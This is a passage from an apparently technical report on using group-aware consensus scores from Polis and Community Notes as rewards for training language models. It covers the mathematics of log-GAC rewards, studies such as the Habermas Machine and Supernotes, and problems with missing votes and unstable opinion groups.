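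This form uses every vote from a rater who belongs to a group, even on an answer that only one group has seen. When a reward is low, the developer can see which group is likely to object. The developer can also change the formula without retraining the reward model, because GAC and the worst-group score use the same estimates. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of a related method, which learns one reward per party and combines them by a product, an average or a minimum. The result improves with more data at the same rate for all three, so the choice between them is a matter of values and has little to do with how hard the rewards are to learn.

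*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that an existing method, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then maximises the lowest reward, did poorly when the group with the lowest reward was a minority. The paper's method first learns what the groups' judgements have in common, and its win rate was up to 20% higher. The equivalent for a GAC reward is one shared network with a small separate output for each group. The shared network can learn common preferences, such as for clear sentences, from all the raters, so a group of 30 doesn't have to provide enough data to train a whole model.

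The groups also have to stay the same across prompts. If the developer clusters the raters again for every batch, "group A" may contain different people each time.

### Combining before or after fitting

Preference pairs and regression combine the groups' votes before the reward model is trained, while separate prediction combines the model's predictions for each group afterwards. With unlimited votes and a perfect reward model, regression on GAC and the product of separate predictions would give the same rewards, but in practice they can differ a lot.

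Suppose half of a set of answers about the car-free city centre sincerely argue for closing it to cars, and the other half are sarcastic and really argue against it. Everyone in group A approves the sincere answers and rejects the sarcastic ones, and group B does the opposite. Every answer has a GAC of 0 if the developer leaves out the pseudocounts. If the reward model can't detect the sarcasm, regression on GAC still learns the correct score of 0 for all of them. Separate prediction learns that each group approves half of these answers, and multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 to get 0.25, the same score as an answer that half of each group really supports.

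In general, for answers that the reward model cannot tell apart,

$$\text{average of } p_A p_B = (\text{average } p_A)(\text{average } p_B) + \text{Cov}(p_A, p_B)$$

The covariance is negative when one group tends to approve what the other rejects. Predicting each group's approval separately leaves this term out, so it overrates answers on the subjects that divide the groups. A more capable reward model reduces the error because it can distinguish between more answers.

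Combining first can favor divisive answers when votes are few. Suppose one kind of answer has 100% approval in group A and 10% in group B, for a true GAC of 0.10. Another kind has 35% in both, for a true GAC of 0.12. If each answer gets one vote from each group, the pseudocounts turn an approval into 2/3 and anything else into 1/3. The average score is then 0.24 for the first kind and 0.20 for the second. A reward model trained on these scores would score the more divisive answers higher, no matter how many answers it was trained on. Separate prediction pools the votes on similar answers before multiplying, and would come close to 0.10 and 0.12.

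Most developers will have few votes per answer, which favours separate prediction. They can check for the covariance error by collecting many votes on a few hundred answers, calculating each answer's actual GAC, and comparing it with the combined prediction. If the predictions are too high mainly on divisive prompts, the reward model is failing to capture something that the raters notice.

The order matters in ordinary preference training too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes as its target the average of all users' utilities, and supports this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Fitting one reward to pooled choices can miss that target. If 70% of raters prefer answer A by a gap of 1 and 30% prefer answer B by a gap of 3, the average utility favours B by 0.2. The pooled choices favour A, with 53% of the comparisons. (This assumes that one person's gap of 3 means the same as another's,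 which is hard to verify.)

### Log GAC as the reward

GAC is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$r(y) = \log \text{GAC}(y) = \sum_{g} \log p_g(y)$$

This reward is convenient because each group adds its own term. Doubling a group's approval always adds 0.69 to the reward, whether approval rises from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The model therefore gains most per percentage point by raising approval in the group that likes its answers least.

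It also has a simple effect on the trained model. As described earlier, developers usually subtract a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, the developer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log \text{GAC}(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

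This problem has an exact solution, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DPO is built on the same kind of solution. To find it, define a candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \text{GAC}(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\log \text{GAC}(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives

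$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term measures the difference between two distributions, and it is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$, so the ideal trained model gives each answer with probability proportional to its starting probability times $\text{GAC}^{1/\beta}$.

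Suppose P and Q are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives Q with probability 0.333/(0.333 + 0.178), or about 65%. The table shows the effect of other penalties and compares log GAC with plain GAC as the reward.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of Q with log GAC | Share of Q with plain GAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 52% |
| 1 | 65% | 54% |
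| 0.5 | 78% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 83% |

Suppose the developer samples answers from the starting model, shows each one to a new panel of one randomly chosen member from each group, and keeps only the answers that the whole panel approves. At $\beta = 1$, the kept answers have exactly the same distribution as the trained model's answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same is true if each answer has to pass two such panels, chosen independently.

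The starting model still has a large influence. If it gives P ten times as often as Q, the trained model at $\beta = 1$ gives Q only 16% of the time, and Q becomes the more likely answer only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.27. Whole answers can differ in starting probability by many powers of ten, while GAC scores in a large consultation may range only from 0.04 to 0.96, so a mild GAC reward may change very little.

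The number of groups also changes the strength of training. If 80% of every group approves of one answer and 60% approves of another, then at $\beta = 1$ and with equal starting probabilities, the better answer ends up with a 64% probability with two groups and 81% with five. Dividing the log reward by the number of groups, which is the same correction as taking the root of GAC, removes this effect and gives 57% in both cases.

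Pseudocounts matter more on a logarithmic scale because, without them, an answer that one group unanimously rejects has a GAC of 0 and a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal model never gives it. With them, a group of $n$ voters contributes at least $\log(1/(n+2))$, which is −1.6 for three voters and −3.5 for thirty. If groups A and B had 70 and 30 raters voting in the same proportions as before, Q's share at $\beta = 1$ would rise from 65% to 92%. A developer using separate predictions should also set a minimum for them, say 0.01, because a prediction that is wrongly close to zero would otherwise dominate the reward.

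Finally, the groups' scores have to be multiplied within each answer, before averaging across answers. A model that alternates between group A's favourite answer and group B's favourite satisfies each group half the time. Multiplying these averages gives 0.25, although neither answer bridges the groups. The average log GAC of those answers would be very low.

### Selecting statements by predicted approval

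Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind built the earliest system close to this design, a model that writes a statement a small panel of people can agree on. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, organised them into 746 panels, and asked for short written opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted 16 statements from a panel's opinions. A reward model then used each member's written opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each draft.

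To choose among the drafts, the system combined the predictions for all the members using a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual benefits into one score for the group. Bakker and colleagues used the $p$-means described earlier, but applied them to individual members with equal weights. They tested the average, the minimum and the product. The product ranks drafts as GAC would if every member were a separate group.

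The main version used the average. Panels preferred its statements to those the same language model produced with prompting alone in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, although members had not written their opinions to win agreement. Panels started out divided on about half of the questions, and in 41% of those cases at least one statement won some agreement from every member.

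The statements reflected members' particular opinions and were not just well-written platitudes. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the prompt, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, but their quality ratings showed no clear difference.

The evidence for the selection step is more modest. The selected drafts won significantly more agreement than random drafts from the same fine-tuned model, but the effect was small. When the researchers selected drafts by the average, the product and the minimum, none of the three formulas did better than the others on its own measure. The only clear difference was the opposite of what they would expect, since drafts selected by the average had a higher minimum than drafts selected by the minimum.

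Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because selecting by the average already helps the most dissatisfied member. The reward model may also have contributed. It was trained on pairwise comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point can differ from member to member. That doesn't affect a ranking by the average, but it can distort the product and the minimum. Predicted approval rates don't have this problem, because zero approval means the same for everyone. Still, anyone who expects GAC to produce different outputs from average approval should test this, since the closest experiment found no such difference.

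Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, regardless of agreement, and used the welfare function's combined score only to choose among finished drafts. They cite research in which this kind of selection did as well as or better than reinforcement learning. Selection is also safer when the reward model is imperfect, because choosing from 16 drafts gives fewer chances to exploit its errors than thousands of training steps do.

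The same line of research led to the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement, collects the members' criticisms and revises it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants used or evaluated the system. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators, in 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in the groups that used the system but not in those that talked without a mediator. The machine's statements represented the majority position better than the human mediators' statements did, and the minority position about equally well.

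The Habermas Machine replaced the welfare function with a voting rule. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the system predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts and picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs by majority preference. It does this four times, and the members then rank the four winners themselves. Rankings avoid having to compare one person's score with another's. But in a choice between two statements, the Schulze method picks the one that more people prefer, so seven members can overrule three.

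Chooi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example of 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If members see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. GAC would give the insult a low score if the minority formed its own group.

### Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback

The published proposal closest to a GAC reward comes from researchers who work on or with Community Notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) suggest letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. The models would then learn from these ratings, a method the researchers call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF).

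Li and colleagues combine ratings after fitting a reward model, which predicts how different types of user would rate a note. The Community Notes algorithm turns the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, the algorithm's bridging score, which is used as the reward. They prefer this to predicting the bridging score directly. They don't mention adding X's limit on how far a note may lean to one side, and without it the reward could favour one-sided notes.

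They see two main risks in the reward itself. A model that only maximises the predicted score may write in a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest extra rewards for notes that try a new style or line of research. The model may also learn to sound convincing without being right. *Beyond the Crowd* (2026) supports this concern, finding that raters of health notes frequently mistake fluent writing for accuracy. If raters on both sides make this mistake, an inaccurate note can still get a high bridging score.

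RLCF was only a proposal in 2025, and Li and colleagues did not train a model or measure any results. *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (Tang, 2025) recommends it for assistants that serve a particular community, and includes such assistants among "tested tools already in use today". The essay gives Polis as an example of how this works in practice. Polis has been tried many times, but the essay reports no assistant trained by RLCF. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback" for a different method, training on citations, which measure popularity among scientists rather than agreement between opposed groups.

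*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) implements the prediction part of RLCF. It trained a network on 2.1 million ratings to predict how a given rater would rate a given note. For each post, a language model combined existing notes into 100 drafts. The system then simulated a jury of randomly chosen raters for each draft and ran their predicted ratings through the Community Notes algorithm. It also removed drafts that were biased, speculative or too long, or that added new links. The best remaining draft became the "Supernote".

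On posts the network had not seen, the simulated jury identified the most helpful existing note 70% of the time, but only 49% when there were more than three to choose from. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note in 75.2% of choices. They also rated it as more helpful than a summary by the same language model without the scoring step 61.5% of the time. The second comparison is the better measure of what the scoring adds, although it also includes the effect of the filters.

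The system draws each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely rating, and anyone who trains on simulated votes should do the same. If every member of two groups has a 60% chance of approving an answer, taking the most likely vote makes approval unanimous and gives a GAC of 1 instead of the correct 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

Supernotes, like the DeepMind systems, selects from finished drafts. By 2026, X was also training models on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that finds misleading posts and proposes notes on them. Miller, Baxter and their colleague Keith Coleman also co-wrote the RLCF proposal. One of the system's two writing models is CN Grok, a version of xAI's Grok trained further on what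 people had previously found helpful. A second customised model predicts whether a note will reach "Helpful" status, and the system discards notes that probably won't. The bridging algorithm decides that status, so the predicting model learns from a score that already combines the ratings, unlike the reward model in the RLCF proposal.

In June 2026 the whole system wrote 41% of all proposed notes on X and 52% of those that reached "Helpful" status, while using 22% of the ratings. But much of this success could come from the rest of the system, which picks promising posts, filters drafts and deletes notes after a few bad ratings. Miller and colleagues don't say whether CN Grok's reward is a bridging score, or describe it at all, and they report no separate results for it.

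A language model can also do well with raters on several sides without any such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months, using prompts, web searches and quality filters. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a 0-to-1 scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. An average over all raters would hide this difference, while a reward based on separate predictions for each group would mostly push the model to improve its notes for right-leaning raters.

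X prohibits the use of its content or programming interfaces to train foundation or frontier models, so a developer who wants to repeat any of this with X's data should check the terms first. X itself could easily test whether training on community feedback produces notes that more raters on both the left and the right accept. When both of the Community Writer's models produce an acceptable note, it submits the one from CN Grok, and on a random 10% of posts it may also submit the one from the ordinary Grok model. X could compare the ratings of these pairs separately for left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

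## Missing votes and unstable opinion groups

In the earlier example with ten raters, if nobody in group B has voted on output P, the pseudocounts set that group's approval rate for P to one half, and P overtakes Q by 0.444 to 0.333. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to score P above Q only because group B never saw P.

| Votes from group B on output P | Estimated approval in group B | GAC of P |
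|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.444 |
| 1 disagree | 1/3 | 0.296 |
| 2 disagree | 1/4 | 0.222 |
| 3 disagree | 1/5 | 0.178 |

A single "disagree" vote from group B puts P back below Q, but a developer with thousands of outputs and few raters will often not have that vote.

### What Polis puts in place of a missing vote

The default of one half is a poor guess for most items. In the 119 Polis consultations Gelauff collected, 81.7% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so the default is probably too low for a typical statement. It is too high for an output like P, which appeals to one group by taking its side. A developer could instead use the group's average approval rate for similar outputs. If group B approves 30% of the outputs that group A likes best, P would start at 0.267, below Q.

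To draw the map, Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes that other people cast on the statement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, suggests that this is crude and objects on democratic grounds that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Remesh trains a model on all the votes it has collected and uses it to infer the missing ones. This method is less crude, but it still attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them.

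Blair and colleagues report a median observation rate (the share of cells in the vote matrix that hold a response) of 15.5% for the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data. At that rate, filling in the matrix adds more than five guesses for every real vote. The Uber consultation was sparser, with 197 statements and an average of 10.57 votes per participant, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

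Filling the gaps with averages also weakens the patterns the map depends on. Suppose votes on two statements have a correlation of 0.6 and are missing at random. Only raters who voted on both statements contribute to the correlation in the completed matrix, so it shrinks to 0.6 times the observation rate. At an observation rate of 15.5%, it is about 0.09. With 100 raters, two unrelated statements can easily show a correlation of 0.1 by chance.

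Polis then moves raters with few votes outwards, which assumes that their missing votes would have followed the same pattern as their existing ones. Small and colleagues concede that this assumption fails because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first. A rater's first few votes therefore make them look more extreme than they are, and moving them outwards exaggerates this.

Polis also fills some cells with votes that nobody cast, because it records each statement's author as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict their views of their own statements. He predicted disagreement for 1,289 of the 6,980 statements he could test (18.5%). Such predictions are often wrong, and authors did favour their own statements slightly more than the next ones they voted on. But one vote matters in a small group. If a member of group B had written P, the automatic "agree"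 would have doubled P's GAC. Model outputs have no human author, so this problem affects developers who ask raters to propose principles.

### Which votes go missing

Polis chooses the next statement for each participant by a weighted lottery. Gelauff gives the weight in the code as

$$\text{priority} = \left[\, a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\left(1 + 8 \cdot 2^{-S/5}\right) \right]^2$$

Here $a$ and $p$ are the smoothed shares of "agree" and "pass" among all $S$ responses to the statement. $E$ is the statement's extremity, or how far a single vote on it would place someone from the centre of the map. The last factor favours new statements. It is 9 with no votes, 5 after five votes and 2 after fifteen.

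The formula gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. If two statements have the same extremity, one that ten people have all approved is 121 times as likely to come up next as one that ten people have all rejected. After thirty unanimous votes each, the ratio is 961. A few early passes can also make a statement unlikely to come up for a long time.

The order in which people arrive can therefore determine a statement's score. Suppose everyone in group A approves a statement and everyone in group B rejects it. If the first ten voters come from group A, Polis keeps showing the statement, and group B soon gets a chance to reject it. If the first ten come from group B, Polis rarely shows it again, and its score may be based on those ten votes and the default of one half for group A.

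Not all Polis data have this bias. Polis gave every statement the same weight until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Anyone who reuses Polis votes should check when people cast them.

People who arrive early also can't vote on later statements unless they return, and only 8.5% of Gelauff's participants did. Participants in that study took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority, so people with minority views may cast fewer votes in the same time.

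Missing votes do the most damage when raters skip items because of their opinion of them. Suppose six of a group's ten members approve an output and four do not, but two of those four skip it because it irritates them. The observed approval rate is then 75% instead of 60%, and a larger group with the same habit would produce the same error.

A statistical model can allow for the possibility that people's opinions affect whether they vote. *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) grouped members of the French National Assembly by their votes, although 85% of the entries were missing. The model estimates how inclined each member is to vote and how much supporting a text changes that inclination. Its groups largely separated the government's supporters from the opposition. However, this approach makes the model more complicated, and its assumptions about absence are hard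 to check without the missing votes.

### Deleting votes from complete ballots

Blair and colleagues tested how missing votes affect bridging scores. Using complete ballots from the 2002 and 2007 French elections, they ranked the candidates by each score and treated those rankings as the truth. They then deleted votes and ranked the candidates again, with 20 trials at each observation rate from 5% to 95%. They deleted votes at random in one version of the test and simulated Polis's lottery in the other.

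The test compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of candidate pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The test compared each score's rankings with that score's own ranking of the full ballots, so it measures stability and not whether the original ranking was good.

When votes were deleted at random, the rankings produced by pairwise disagreement and the $p$-mean stayed close to their originals, but GAC's correlation with its original ranking fell noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained. The gap between GAC and the other two measures widened under simulated Polis routing, where GAC's correlation was negative in both elections at low observation rates. At those rates, a developer using GAC would have tended to reward the candidates with the lowest true scores.

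Blair and colleagues point out that the median observation rate of real Polis data, 15.5%, falls in the range where GAC did badly. But the French ballots had only 16 and 12 candidates, and the test kept Polis's rule that a voter needs seven votes to join a group. Randomly deleting votes until 15.5% remain leaves the average voter with about two. The table uses a binomial calculation to show how many voters would still qualify.

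| Observation rate | Qualifying voters in 2002 (of 2,597) | Qualifying voters in 2007 (of 2,836) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2,007 | about 1,098 |
| 25% | about 207 | about 40 |
| 15.5% | about 17 | about 2 |

Two voters are too few to identify opinion groups. At the same observation rate, each person would cast about 20 votes in a consultation with 128 statements, the median in Gelauff's collection. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using GAC when there are few items and most votes are missing, but weaker evidence about a typical Polis consultation.

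Blair and colleagues think GAC did badly because it relies on a single clustering. Unreliable groups explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one, for which the pseudocounts are a likely cause. Even the leading candidates had approval rates below 50%, but the pseudocounts give a candidate with no votes in a group an estimated approval rate of 50% there. Polis's lottery shows unpopular candidates less often, so they are more likely to get this inflated estimate, the same error that puts P above Q.

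The results for first place were more mixed. Pairwise disagreement recovered the top candidate most often overall. GAC did about as well as the $p$-mean in 2002 but much worse in 2007. On the three smaller sets of ballots, GAC's performance was closer to that of the other scores, though it often missed the winner in one of the two poster competitions.

### Estimating scores without filling the gaps

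Pairwise disagreement and the $p$-mean don't need a completed matrix. For each split, Blair and colleagues estimate the approval rates from the raters who voted on both the item being scored, $x$, and the item that defines the split, $y$:

$$\hat p_{x|y} = \frac{\text{number of raters who approve both } x \text{ and } y}{\text{number of raters who approve } y \text{ and voted on } x}$$

They use the same method to estimate the rate among the raters who reject $y$, and they estimate the share of raters who approve $y$ from everyone who voted on it. They then put these estimates into the usual formulas.

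Blair and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true scores as the number of raters grows, under certain conditions. The probability that a rater votes on an item may depend on the item but not on the rater. That probability must not be close to zero for any item, and no item's approval rate may be close to 0% or 100%. For a $p$-mean with a finite $p$, every item also needs some minimum approval on both sides of every split. Pairwise disagreement and the $p$-mean at $p = -\infty$ don't need this last condition.

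For pairwise disagreement, a sufficient number of raters is

$$n = \frac{9000\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \gamma^3}$$

where $m$ is the number of items, $\varepsilon$ the allowed error, $\delta$ the allowed probability of exceeding it, and $\gamma$ the smaller of the lowest voting probability and the smallest share of raters on either side of any item. With 100 items, an error of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and $\gamma = 0.15$, the formula asks for about two billion raters. Blair and colleagues offer such worst-case bounds as a guide to what matters, and their estimators did well with fewer than 3,000 voters. The number of items matters little, since doubling it to 200 raises the requirement by only 9%. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies it by eight.

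The condition about raters is the most likely to fail. The simulated lottery didn't test this condition, because it selected candidates regardless of the voter's opinion of them. A developer can come close to meeting the condition by assigning outputs to raters at random and requiring an answer.

The estimators also need raters who voted on the same items. The Seattle wage consultation had 339 voters and an observation rate of 15.7%. If the missing votes were random, about eight people would have voted on both statements in a given pair, or roughly four on each side of an even split. Averaging over 54 statements reduces much of the noise, but no estimator can use a pair if nobody voted on both statements.

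### Groups that depend on the history of the votes

Polis recalculates its groups as votes come in, and each calculation starts from the previous result. Gelauff's regrouping uses only the final votes, so it leaves out this history. It matched Polis's reported number of groups in only 70 of 112 consultations and produced five groups about four times as often. Gelauff does not argue that either set of numbers is more correct.

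Gelauff could not reproduce the groups Polis reported from its exported files. Chance explains little of the difference, since six random starting points gave identical groups in 97.8% of cases across 180 consultations. The difference comes from the intermediate states, which the exports don't include. An outside auditor would therefore be unable to verify the groups behind a GAC score.

Regrouping participants can change scores a great deal. Blair and colleagues checked their own GAC code on a consultation with 371 statements, and it matched Polis's scores exactly when they used Polis's groups. When they used groups from their own k-means run on the same votes, Kendall's τ fell to 0.773, so about 11% of statement pairs changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565.

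Errors in the groups also favour divisive outputs. Suppose there are two groups of equal size with approval rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, and the clustering puts a share $e$ of each group into the other. The observed product, without pseudocounts, is then

$$p_A\,p_B + e(1-e)(p_A - p_B)^2$$

The extra term is zero when both groups approve at the same rate, and it grows with the square of the difference. If group A unanimously approves an output and group B unanimously rejects it, the correct score is 0. With 10% of raters in the wrong group, the output scores 0.09. With 29%, it scores 0.21, almost as high as an output that half of each group supports. Collecting more votes on the output doesn't remove this error.

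### How many raters judge the same output

Existing preference datasets are much worse suited to GAC than Polis data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers who analyse them typically have only the prompts, the responses and a label for the preferred response. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a standard benchmark, as having this form. Without a record of who gave each label, researchers can't build a vote matrix, which needs a row for each rater.

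Some datasets collect several judgements per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which 227 annotators produced four judgements on each of 10,461 comparisons, or 1.8% of the possible votes. The researchers kept only one of the four to imitate typical training data. This discards a lot of information, since *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found real disagreement about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. HelpSteer2, the other dataset in that study, has three to five annotators for each of 12,000 comparisons.

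PRISM includes detailed information about its raters, but no two of them rated the same response. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 1,500 participants and 68,371 scored responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants held their own conversations with the models and rated the responses they received. Because raters share no responses, a clustering algorithm cannot use the scores to find which raters judge alike.

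The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to what GAC needs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and presents this overlap as useful for social choice methods. If ten raters split evenly between two groups, each group has only five votes per item, and an estimate of a true 60% approval rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

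| Data | Raters per item | Observation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | 79 (median in Gelauff's collection) | 15.5% (median in PrefLib) |
| Community Alignment | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | not reported |
| MultiPref | 4 of 227 | 1.8% |
| PRISM | 1 of 1,500 | 0.07% |
| HH-RLHF | 1 label, rater not recorded | unknown |

The observation rate alone can mislead because finding groups and scoring outputs require different data. To find groups, a developer needs raters who judged the same items. Two MultiPref annotators share 2.4 comparisons on average. That is not far below the three statements that two participants would share in a Polis consultation with 128 statements and a 15.5% observation rate. To score an output, the developer needs enough votes from each group, and MultiPref's four judgements are far too few. Most of these datasets also record comparisons or scores, which a developer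 would first have to convert into votes.

### Anchor items

A developer collecting new feedback can have every rater vote on the same anchor items and use only those votes to find the opinion groups. Each of the other outputs then needs votes from every group, but raters don't have to judge the same outputs.

Suppose 1,000 raters each cast 60 votes, 30 of them on the same 30 anchor items. Every rater has voted on every anchor item, so Polis's method can use those votes without guessing missing ones or correcting for raters with few votes. The anchor items take half of all votes, but if the raters form two equal groups, the other 30,000 votes are enough to give each of 1,500 outputs ten votes from each group. Every output then has a usable score, even though less than 4% of the whole matrix is filled.

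Halpern and colleagues show why overlap matters with an example in which half of the voters approve only candidate 1 and the other half approve only candidates 2 and 3. All three candidates have 50% approval, so the totals cannot show that 2 and 3 have the same supporters. Finding this out requires votes from people who judged at least two of the candidates.

The number of anchors needed depends on how sharply they divide people. Suppose each anchor has 80% approval in one group and 20% in the other, and the developer assigns raters to the group whose side they take more often. With seven anchors, about 3% of raters end up in the wrong group. If the split is only 60–40, 29% end up in the wrong group with seven anchors, and 13% still do with 31. A developer can find divisive items in a small pilot.

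The choice of anchors also affects which disagreements the groups reflect. If all the anchors concern politics, the groups won't reflect a dispute over humour or medical advice. The developer should draw anchors from every major subject in the training data and publish them, since whoever picks them has considerable control over the groups. Keeping the anchors separate from the outputs to be scored also prevents the votes on an output from being used to form the groups that judge it.

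Gelauff's results suggest that people will complete a set of about 30 statements. In consultations with few available statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them in a first session, compared with 15% in consultations with many. Participants with fewer statements also cast more votes, 33 against 27, in the same time, just under four minutes. This was not a controlled experiment, so the short list may not be the cause. For paid raters, voting on the anchor statements can be part of the job.

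If an existing dataset has no overlap in what participants rated, the developer can use groups defined in advance. PRISM records each participant's demographics, stated values and preferences for how AI should behave, and the developer could group participants by any of these.

### A minimum number of votes from each group

The simplest way to guard against the error with P is to withhold an output's score until every group has cast enough votes on it. Ten votes per group is a reasonable minimum for a rough ranking. An approval rate near 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten votes and 10 points with 25. Pseudocounts also distort the score little at ten votes, because a group that unanimously rejects an output multiplies its score by 0.083 instead of 0.

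The minimum number of raters has to apply to each group separately. A random sample of 20 raters from a population split 90–10 includes two people from the smaller group on average, but 12% of such samples include none. Once the groups are known, the developer can send each output to a fixed number of raters from each group.

If an output has too few votes, the developer should collect more instead of dropping it. Under a lottery like Polis's, outputs with few votes are often those that early voters disliked, so dropping them would remove many examples of what the model should avoid. If the developer can't collect more votes, they can use the separate predictions described earlier to estimate a group's approval from similar outputs, and should mark these scores as predictions.

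Halpern and colleagues support using earlier votes to choose which statements participants vote on next. They aim to select a few statements that fairly represent all participants. With a plan fixed in advance, the number of voters needed in the worst case grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements. Their adaptive method shows incoming participants the statements that look promising so far, and the number of voters it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

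A developer can similarly send more raters to outputs whose rank is uncertain. Which votes are missing then depends on earlier votes, as in Polis, so the system should record how likely it was to show each output to each rater. The developer can then give more weight to votes from unlikely assignments. Gelauff recommends that platforms keep such records.

### Resampling the raters

Resampling shows how much the scores depend on who happened to take part:

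1. Draw a new panel of the same size at random from the existing raters, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Find the groups again and recalculate every score.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. For each pair of outputs, record how often each one scores higher. For each pair of raters, record how often they land in the same group.

The developer should resample whole raters rather than single votes, because one person's votes are correlated. The grouping of two raters is stable if they share a group in nearly every run or in almost none. If most pairs share a group about as often as they would under random grouping, GAC has no reliable groups to use, and overall approval or pairwise disagreement would be a safer target.

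In the example with ten raters, resampling within the two groups puts Q ahead of P in about 87% of runs, with a tie in 6%. The developer could set a threshold, such as 90%, and leave pairs below it, including this one, out of the training data. The developer could instead use the frequency as a fractional target, so that the reward model learns less from uncertain pairs.

Polis's procedure always returns at least two groups, so resampling alone doesn't show whether real groups exist. To test whether they do, the developer can shuffle the votes on each anchor item among the raters. This keeps each item's approval rate but removes any tendency for the same raters to agree across items. If the real votes don't have a higher silhouette score than the shuffled votes, the groups are probably an artefact.

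The 87% is also too optimistic. All three members of group B rejected P, so they reject it in every resample, although a fourth member might have approved it. If raters who dislike an output tend to skip it, their votes are also missing from every resample. Detecting these errors requires asking more people and recording who declined to answer.

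## Comparisons, ratings, text and behaviour as feedback

An approval vote records whether a rater accepts an output, but most feedback on language models takes other forms. Raters compare two answers, score them from 1 to 5 or write comments, and users press a heart or complain in their next message. A developer can convert any of this feedback into a vote matrix and calculate group-aware consensus (GAC) from it, but the conversion adds assumptions that can determine which output gets the highest score.

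### Comparisons have no zero point

A comparison shows that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y, but not whether the rater finds either one acceptable. A rater who prefers X may think both are excellent or both are terrible.

A developer who only has comparisons might adapt GAC by multiplying the shares of each group that prefer X, doing the same for Y, and rewarding the answer with the larger product. Suppose each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind most reward models. If $d_g$ is the utility of X minus the utility of Y for group $g$, the share of the group that prefers X is

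$$p_g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_g}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = e^{d_g}$$

Dividing the product for X by the product for Y gives

$$\frac{\prod_g p_g}{\prod_g (1-p_g)} = \prod_g e^{d_g} = e^{\sum_g d_g}$$

This ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the groups' utility differences sum to more than 0. The rule therefore gives each group's difference equal weight, so a strong preference in one group can outweigh another group's objection.

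Suppose the difference is +3 in group A and −2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer X | 95.3% | 11.9% | 0.114 |
| Prefer Y | 4.7% | 88.1% | 0.042 |

X wins by a factor of $e^{1}$, or 2.7, although only 12% of group B prefer it.

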